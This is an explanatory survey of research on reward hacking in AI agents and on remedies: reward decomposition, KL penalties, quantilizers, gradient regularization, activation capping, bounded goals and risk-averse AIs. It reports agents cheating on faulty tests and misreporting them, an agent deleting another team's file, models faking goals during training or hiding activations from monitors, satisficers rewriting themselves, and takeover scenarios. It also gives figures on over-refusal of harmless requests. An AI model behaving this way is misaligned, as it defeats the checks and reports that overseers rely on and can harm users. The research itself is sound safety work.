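Cheating can also return without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with teams of AI agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The rules prohibited cheating and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

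In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Vaid then tried several ways of rejecting the cheat. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

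Agents cheated much less when cheats were rejected than when they were accepted, but still far more than agents working alone. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a faulty test that honest code can't pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would reduce cheating.

Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem, where they had no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen a cheat. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked as accepted, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

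Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. In a separate experiment with unlabeled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

The choice of model mattered even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the experiments used programming problems with a single faulty test, so this doesn't show that the model would resist other kinds of cheating.

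### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using.

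The table's figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. The rest come from Gray Swan's page.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
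| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't have patched the exploits in these scenarios one by one. The low rates are therefore evidence that training can reduce cheating in situations developers did not specifically prepare for. They don't show which methods achieved this, or whether the remaining cheating has become harder to detect.

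The ranking may also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but never in Vaid's. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns against combining cheating rates from different benchmarks and recommends checking whether the cheating persists after developers close the loophole.

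### Changing what training rewards

Penalizing visible signs of misconduct can also teach a model to hide them, so some researchers have tried to change the objective behind the cheating instead of penalizing each form it takes.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for the part of a learned reward that encourages exploits. They collect a model's answers from before and after preference training, and train a network to pick out the later ones. The network's score serves as an estimate of what the preference training rewarded. They then break the score down into contributions from many small features of the text, such as repetition, padding or needless caveats.

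Next they take a few hundred examples of known exploits and flag the features that contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual to the scores of those examples. This splits the estimated reward into a part from the flagged features and a "clean" part from everything else. The developer can retrain the model on the clean part alone, or also subtract points for the flagged part.

| Reward used in training | True quality | Gap between reward and true quality | Harmless requests refused |
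|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Clipped reward | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Clean part minus a penalty on the flagged part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The first two measures come from a synthetic test in which the researchers knew the true reward. The true score rose, whereas a new exploit that seriously damaged quality would have lowered it. The refusal measure comes from a separate test of overcautious models, which became more willing to answer harmless requests and no less likely to refuse harmful ones. This is one of the better examples of a fix that worked without creating a serious new problem.

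Penalizing the flagged features worked slightly better than ignoring them, so penalties themselves are not the problem. A penalty on the feature that earns the reward covers more than a ban on one behavior, because many variants of an exploit share that feature. But training continues to reward any exploit that nobody has flagged, because it stays in the "clean" part. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs examples of known exploits, which limits its use against unexpected ones.

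Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found that as a model began to exploit its training tasks, it also did worse on every test of misaligned behavior, including deception, blackmail scenarios and sabotage of a coding project. Ordinary safety training fixed only part of this. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the model could behave well on prompts like those used in the safety training while remaining misaligned on agentic tasks, where it acts with tools over many steps.

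Anthropic found that adding one line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the wider misalignment. The proposed explanation, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), is that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with other bad behavior, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions may start behaving badly in other ways too. If the instructions permit cheating, learning to cheat would not have this effect.

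With this method, known as inoculation prompting, a model can still cheat during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited a loophole in an arithmetic task nearly 100% of the time while the training prompt contained a line of this kind. When the researchers removed the line for testing, the cheating almost disappeared.

The effect of rewording the prompt carried over well to testing, so it seems too strong to say, as the commentary that quotes Anthropic's explanation does, that a fix that relies on a prompt's wording is no fix at all. But a model that has practiced an exploit thousands of times can still use it, and a later prompt that resembles the one from training might bring it back.

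## Does limiting how far a model is optimized work better than capping its reward?

A reward cap limits what a model can earn from an answer. A developer can instead limit how far training moves the model's behavior from a version the developer trusts. A cap alone lets the model's behavior change completely, as long as the new behavior earns no more than the ceiling. If the developer limits only movement, an answer can earn any score, but making it more common counts toward the limit. A bank sets a similar limit when it pays a trader a share of every profit but restricts how far the portfolio may depart from an approved one.

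### The KL penalty and early stopping

The usual limit on movement is the KL penalty from the first section. The policy π should maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the policy that does this best gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy never gives an answer, no reward can make it appear, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out.

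Early stopping is a simpler limit, in which the developer ends training before the policy has moved too far. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose and then fell along a curve that *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes as roughly quadratic. If it were exactly quadratic, a run that went twice as far as the best stopping point would lose everything it had gained. To stop at the right time, the developer needs a measure of quality besides the reward, such as occasional human ratings. Early stopping also doesn't prevent exploits that the model learns near the start of training.

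### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter limit, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it; MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the AI safety organization where Taylor worked. A quantilizer chooses an action in three steps:

1. Start from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often a person would take each one.
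2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the proxy.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative frequencies of the trusted distribution.

A program could approximate this with q = 0.01 by drawing 10,000 actions from the trusted distribution and choosing at random among the 100 that score highest.

The guarantee follows from the third step. The top fraction originally had a total probability of q and now has a probability of one, so each action in it becomes 1/q times as likely. The quantilizer never takes the others. If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Then

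expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much harm on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, and however badly the proxy overrates them. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy under this kind of limit. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, giving that full increase to the top-scoring actions produces the highest expected proxy score.

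### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people cause a disaster once in 1,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one in every ten. The limit also applies to good actions, so if people would think of a brilliant plan once in a million tries, the quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed proxy. On all three tasks they did better than an agent trained to maximize the proxy. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, however, they did somewhat worse on two tasks and clearly better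 only on the hopping task with q = 0.01. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from staying close to what people do.

A quantilizer can also perform badly overall while staying within its bound on harm. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so they average to zero. If the actions in the top 1% on the proxy all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer loses 100 every time. The guarantee still holds, because it allows an average harm of up to 5,000. Carey therefore proves a useful guarantee only for cases where the value missing from the proxy has an upper limit.

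Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, and a person would make each of them 1% of the time. The person would cause the disaster once in 10²⁰ tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses afresh at each step could make all ten choices with certainty if each one ranks highest on the proxy. Choosing among whole ten-step plans would keep the chance of disaster to at most one in 10¹⁸, but the quantilizer would then have to compare complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions by assuming that the harms from different steps are independent, so the extension doesn't cover disasters like this one.

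Drawing and ranking samples also takes a lot of computation when q is very small, because a program needs about 1/q samples to find one action in the top fraction q. In a discussion published by the research group Forethought, one of the people proposing a different kind of cautious AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### One rare action under both limits

Suppose the trusted policy takes a harmful action one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise this to at most one time in 10,000. The table shows how much KL divergence a policy needs to make the action more common if it leaves the relative frequencies of all other actions unchanged.

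| New probability of the harmful action | Increase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 times | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 times | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 times | 1.06 |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 times | 6.2 |

Making the harmful action 10,000 times as likely takes a KL divergence of only 0.08. Moving from 50–50 to 90–10 between two harmless answers, the first section's example, takes more than four times as much. KL divergence weights the change in each action's probability by how often the new policy takes that action, so even a large relative increase adds little if the action stays rare. The quantilizer has a KL divergence of up to log(100), or 4.6. If a developer allowed any policy within that limit, the probability of the harmful action could rise to 38%.

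Under a KL penalty, shifting the harmful action's probability from one in a million to one in 100 is worthwhile only if its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by about 9.2β. A reward cap limits how large this gap can be. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, then Z in the formula for the best policy is at least one, and no answer can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely. With B = 4.6β, that is 100 times, the same limit as the quantilizer's. This guarantee about each answer requires both the penalty and the cap, because even a capped exploit can take over completely if there is no penalty, and a large enough uncapped reward can overcome any penalty. The guarantee applies to the exact best policy, which real training only approximates.

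### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors in the reward can be large enough to defeat a KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as is common for financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward that equals true quality plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet do no better in true quality than the reference policy. The paper calls this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

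The proof builds such a policy from rare answers. For a high score t, the policy raises the combined probability of all answers scoring above t to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The table shows the KL divergence when the reference policy's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed).

| Score t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
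|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When errors in the reward have a heavy tail, a policy can get the same gain in reward while staying closer to the reference policy by aiming for rarer and more extreme errors. Its answers are almost always the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. When the tail is light, extreme scores are so rare under the reference policy that aiming for them doesn't reduce how far the new policy has to move.

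A quantilizer has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues show that selecting answers that score above a rising threshold also doesn't improve true quality when errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of quality. A quantilizer with a very small q selects answers in the same way. Its bound on harm still holds, but it doesn't improve quality under these conditions.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 answers written by a language model, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but its results on random text were less clear. The researchers also searched for text with unusually high scores. If a model gave 1% of its answers using the best text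 they found, the KL divergence would be 13 and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. That exploit is hardly worthwhile, though a stronger search might find better ones.

Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose a reward model is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers that were overrated by chance, so selecting strongly for high scores brings quality back to average. Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails but doesn't fix this problem. It can also distort the goal. For example, clipping a stock-trading model's rewards would penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

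### When the reference policy is only an imitation

In language-model training, the reference policy is usually a model that predicts human text, not a person. Cohen and colleagues argue that this weakens the KL penalty. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to behavior that the people it imitates would never show, especially if the behavior is simple. Training can then make that behavior more likely with only a small KL penalty. They prove this for an idealized predictor and show that more training data hardly helps, because simple new situations keep turning up.

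They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The total KL allowance for each conversation was 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). With 20 nats, the model used much of the allowance early in the conversation to switch to silence, and staying silent then used almost none. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher 85% of the time with the smaller allowance and 89% with the larger.

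A limit of 10 nats on total KL divergence still allows a model to always do something that the reference model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Longer conversations with the same total limit had at least as large a share of silent turns, even though the KL per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

The proposed remedy changes the reference policy. The new policy would consider several plausible models of the person and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If even one model gives an action zero probability, the KL penalty forbids it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the system would ask a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody has a practical version yet, and it would need people available to answer.

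### Choosing how to measure movement

How distance from the trusted policy is measured matters as much as how much of it is allowed. The next table uses the earlier example of a harmful action that the trusted policy takes once in a million times. Each limit is just loose enough to permit a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

| Measure of movement | Limit | Highest probability of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
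| Largest increase for any action | 100 times | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over answers drawn from the new policy, minus one. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so a 10,000-fold increase counts as about 9. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, regardless of how rare the event was before. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference policy is perfect.

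*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a χ² penalty that compares how often two policies end up in each situation, called their occupancy measures. The usual penalty compares the actions the policies choose in each situation. Suppose a delivery robot acts as before at 999 of 1,000 steps, but early in the day takes a turn it used to take once in 100 times. Its choices have changed by an average KL of only 0.0046 per step, yet it spends most of the day in places it rarely visited before. A penalty based on occupancy measures takes all of that time into account.

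Their guarantee applies to a proxy that has a correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

The square root is the most that the proxy's errors could have contributed to the gain. Suppose χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9. With a correlation of 0.8, the true gain is at least 0.38. With a correlation of 0.3, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.18, so the developer should hold the policy closer to the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up, describes the method this way. But a developer who can't measure the true reward can only estimate the correlation.

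Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and on language-model training from human preferences. Penalizing changes in situations gave a higher true reward in all four. In some, they struggled to find a strength for the usual penalty that prevented reward hacking but still allowed a worthwhile improvement. Results with χ² also depended less on the penalty's strength than results with KL, and were often better. But when a model writes one answer and stops, the only situation is the user's prompt, which the model doesn't influence, so any large benefit would have to come from the change from KL to χ².

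### Steering training towards reliable rewards

Limiting how far a model can move also holds back useful changes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. The paper's alternative steers the model towards regions where the reward is more likely to be accurate, without limiting how far it moves.

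The gradient shows how fast the average reward changes as training adjusts the model. At a sharp peak, small changes in an answer cause large changes in its reward. If true quality changes more gradually, the peak is probably an error in the reward. Gradient regularization therefore maximizes

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5 models. In the first test below, GPT-4.1 Nano compared the answers of a model with 3 billion parameters with reference answers. In the second, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems while another small model graded its work.

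| Training | Win rate on general instructions | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% |

Without a limit, models in the mathematics test learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The comparison with KL is fairly strong, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method in the first test. However, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the win rates partly measure how well a model learned those preferences.

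Gradient regularization also reduced a shift of effort from hard questions to easy ones. In another mathematics test, where a rule checked the answers, accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 of unregularized training rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of questions but fell from 39.0% to 37.6% on the second-hardest group. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the second-hardest group rose from 39.8% to 41.8%.

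Another experiment suggests that distance from the starting point is not itself the problem. Ackermann and colleagues kept the KL penalty but regularly replaced the reference policy with the current model. On a summarization task, these resets raised one small model's win rate from 62% to 78%, which simply weakening the ordinary penalty did not achieve. The resets did not help a larger model from another family. Gradient regularization could also fail where the reward is wrong over a broad region, as when it generally favors long answers, because there would be no sharp peak to avoid.

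### Capping an internal signal

Activation capping limits a signal inside the model while it is working, without any further training. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared the activations of Qwen3.5-27B in passages where it planned to cheat with those in passages where it refused. The difference gave them a direction v associated with cheating. At each step, they measured how far the activations h pointed in that direction, a number p, and removed anything above a threshold τ:

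new h = h − max(0, p − τ) × v

Nothing changes below the threshold. An experiment tested this on 30 programming tasks, with two runs of each. One version of every task had faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating, and the original version showed whether the model could still program.

| Method | Cheated | Submitted honest work | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
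| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Constant shift away from cheating | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The cap at −8 reduced cheating by 24 percentage points but increased honest submissions by only 12. The share of runs that ended in neither, for example because the model never submitted an answer, rose by the other 12 points. With only 60 runs per method, these differences are imprecise.

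Simpler methods did about as well as the cap. A constant shift moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the model seems about to cheat. Written rules need no access to the model's activations, but they lost most of their effect when the user added one sentence telling the model to ignore them. Meek and colleagues did not report how the cap performs under that instruction. On tasks outside programming, the most effective cap, which used a newly fitted direction and threshold, cut cheating from 42% to 18%, while unusable answers rose from 4% to 8%.

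Activation capping limits only one dimension, like a cap on one component of pay, so the model could in principle cheat in a way the signal doesn't detect. Nothing in these experiments pushed the model to find such a way, because its parameters stayed fixed. Training with the cap in place could add that pressure, and Meek and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to hide their activations from monitors. They therefore use the signal only when the model is running, not during training.

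## Would an AI with a bounded goal stop when it has enough?

A reward cap applies during training, when developers use the reward to adjust a model. By the end of training, the model may pursue a goal, meaning that it chooses actions for their results. That goal may have no limit even if the reward was capped. Suppose developers train a robot to pack boxes and stop the reward at 100 boxes per shift, but the robot never manages more than 90. A robot that aims to pack 100 boxes and one that aims to pack as many as possible would behave identically, so training can't favor one over the other. They would behave differently only if they could pack more than 100, for example with faster arms or a longer shift.

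*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) discusses what AI researchers call goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns an unintended goal. This can happen even if developers reward the AI accurately every time. An AI that understood its situation might also fake the intended goal during training so that developers would deploy it. Capping an AI's reward therefore doesn't guarantee that its goal will be bounded, and even an AI with a bounded goal may not stop.

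### From quantity to certainty

The best-known argument that such an AI would not stop comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, describes an agent that wants ten paperclips and nothing else. Even when it seems to have them, it always values becoming more certain of the count over stopping. It could recount them, buy better sensors, or build computers to look for errors in its own memory. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense.

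Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it has met the target and 0 if it hasn't. Its expected utility, the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, is then its chance of success. Suppose also that each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt about whether it has met the target.

| Check | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
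| Second | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| Third | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| Sixth | 0.9999999 | 0.99999999 | 0.00000009 |

If the agent loses 0.001 for each check, it makes the first and stops, because the second would gain only 0.0009. If it loses 0.00001 for each, it makes three. If it loses nothing, it never stops. If each check also needs ten times as many computers as the one before, starting from ten, the sixth needs a million. The cap has moved the pressure from getting more to being more certain. All the checks together can never gain more than 0.01, but that doesn't limit what the agent uses to get it.

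The argument therefore depends on what the agent gives up by acting further. For an agent with several goals, every check uses resources it could have spent on something else. A deadline also helps, because if the goal is to have ten paperclips at midnight, nothing the agent does afterward can change whether it succeeded. It still has a reason to keep checking until then.

Risk can also deter an agent with a bounded goal. Suppose the agent is already 99.9% sure of success, and seizing more computers carries a 1% chance that people will respond by destroying the paperclips. Seizing them could raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points but would risk lowering it by about 1, so the agent leaves the computers alone. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible might accept the same risk for a large enough factory. A bounded goal can make an agent more cautious, but mainly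 while people can still resist it. Bostrom's argument is strongest for an agent so powerful that it can gather resources with almost no effort or risk.

### Is a satisficer driven to maximize?

A satisficer is an agent that seeks a good enough outcome instead of the best one. It seems to avoid endless checking, because it can accept some doubt. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. The agent meets its target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since the expected number is then nine.

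This agent differs from one that maximizes a utility capped at nine paperclips. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that only the first would settle for a tiny chance of an enormous number of paperclips. The table compares the two agents on three plans.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting none above nine | Satisficer with a target of nine | Maximizer with a ceiling at nine |
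|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 | Acceptable | Best |
| A 90% chance of ten | 9 | 8.1 | Acceptable | Worse |
| A 1% chance of 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | Acceptable | Worst |

The maximizer with a ceiling rejects long shots but always seeks more certainty. The satisficer doesn't need that extra certainty, but its definition allows a long shot and doesn't determine which of the three plans it will choose.

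Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it is at least as good as a satisficer by the satisficer's own measure. If reaching the target directly is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the satisficer might as well rewrite itself. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have banned every version of this move.

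Several readers objected that a satisficer whose expected utility is already above the target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would certainly meet the target, while staying a satisficer might not. Another reader gave an example in which staying a satisficer falls short. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5 on average. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect nine, enough to meet her target, so she rewrites herself as one before the show.

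Sally would have had no reason to rewrite herself if her target had been 8.5, or if she could have planned in advance to refuse the nine and then stuck to the plan. A satisficer is therefore driven to maximize only when its ordinary way of choosing would miss the target. Otherwise it is permitted to maximize but doesn't have to, and what it does depends on how it breaks ties. A low target offers some protection because it makes a satisficer less likely to need to maximize, but one that is only permitted to maximize is still dangerous if the maximizing plan is the easiest to carry out.

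A satisficer can also be dangerous because of what it builds. One reader noted that a simple way to reach a target is to create a helper that gathers as many resources as it can, and that helper may continue after the satisficer has reached its target. Requiring the agent never to fall below its target again wouldn't solve this. Armstrong expected such an agent to blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, since its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

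### Penalties on side effects

Bostrom's agent keeps going because its goal gives it no reason to avoid further action, so another approach is to penalize it for changing the world. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2017 that designers use many measurements unrelated to the AI's task to compare the world with one in which nobody had switched the AI on, and reduce the AI's utility for making the two differ. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalize an agent for making situations harder to reach, so breaking a vase brings a larger penalty than moving it. Alexander Turner and colleagues penalize changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Because their penalty covers gains as well as losses, it also discourages an agent from acquiring a million computers as a precaution.

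Any such penalty needs a baseline, and a poorly chosen one can lead the agent to undo its good work. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the baseline is the world without the robot, where the vase breaks, the robot can collect its reward and then avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

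Suppose the rescue earns 10 points, and each change that counts costs 4.

| What the robot does | Compared with a world without the robot | Compared at each step with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Rescues it and then puts it back | 10 | 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 |

The second baseline, which Turner and colleagues use, solves this case. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so putting it back counts as a further change. But the same baseline can discourage a robot from cleaning up after itself. If the robot opened a window and rain is now coming in, closing the window also counts as a change compared with doing nothing. Designers want an agent to undo its harmful effects and keep its beneficial ones. To tell them apart, the agent needs some of the knowledge of human values that a general penalty was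 meant to make unnecessary.

### Aiming for a range

If the trouble with a satisficer is that its target has no upper limit, designers could add one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that gets a range of acceptable results instead of a quantity to maximize. The range can cover several measures at once. In one example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, and buying twenty wouldn't be a greater success.

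At each step, the agent picks an action and works out which later results would still keep the overall average within the range. Those results become its goal for the next step. If the chosen action would take the average too high or too low, the agent gives some probability to another action that would move it in the opposite direction. Dima and colleagues prove that this method always meets a feasible goal if the agent starts from suitable reference plans.

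The guarantee applies only to the average over many runs. Suppose a cautious plan makes 6 paperclips and an ambitious one makes 18. An agent with a target of 10 can choose the cautious plan two-thirds of the time and the ambitious one a third of the time. It then averages exactly 10 paperclips without making 10 in any run. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent should prefer actions that reduce this variation between runs.

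Users can also set ranges for the probabilities of events, such as a high chance of finishing a task and a low chance of an accident. These ranges can stop short of 100%, which offers an answer to Bostrom. An agent told to succeed between 95% and 99% of the time gets no credit for doing better, so it has no reason to build computers to push its chance of success above 99%. In return, the user accepts a failure rate of at least 1%.

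Many actions will usually keep the agent within its range, so it can choose among them based on safety. It could favor actions that resemble what people do, or avoid situations where an internal fault could throw the world into disorder. Dima and colleagues warn against maximizing such measures, since this would bring back the original problem. They suggest choosing partly at random, with safer actions more likely, as quantilizers do.

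So far the method needs a complete model of a fairly simple world in which no situation repeats. Early results suggest that an agent could learn the necessary plans by trial and error when it has one measure to track. The guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate, and it does not protect anything the user leaves out of the range.

### Risk-averse AIs

Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI may turn out to have the wrong goal, and ask what would keep it from rebelling. Their proposal is to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. People could then pay a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to cooperate. They recommend the utility function

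u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures how risk-averse it is. Utility never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because 0.33 is more than 0.32. It would take the gamble over a certain $5.

Now suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would otherwise end up with nothing. The expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, a payment of about $394 would be enough. If it discounts future income by 10% a year, that is equivalent to an income of about 10 cents a day. At the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98% of the universe, because a 51% chance of getting that much is worth the same to it as a 50% chance of getting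 everything.

This proposal relies on the shift from quantity to certainty. A huge prize is worth hardly more to the AI than a modest one, so it chooses mainly based on which it is more likely to get, and people try to make payment for cooperating more likely than a successful takeover. The proposal fails if the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid. If it put its chance of a successful takeover at 52% and its chance of payment at 51%, no payment would be large enough. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that extremely powerful AIs may be that confident. They hope to make deals with earlier AIs, which could reveal their own misalignment or help with safety research.

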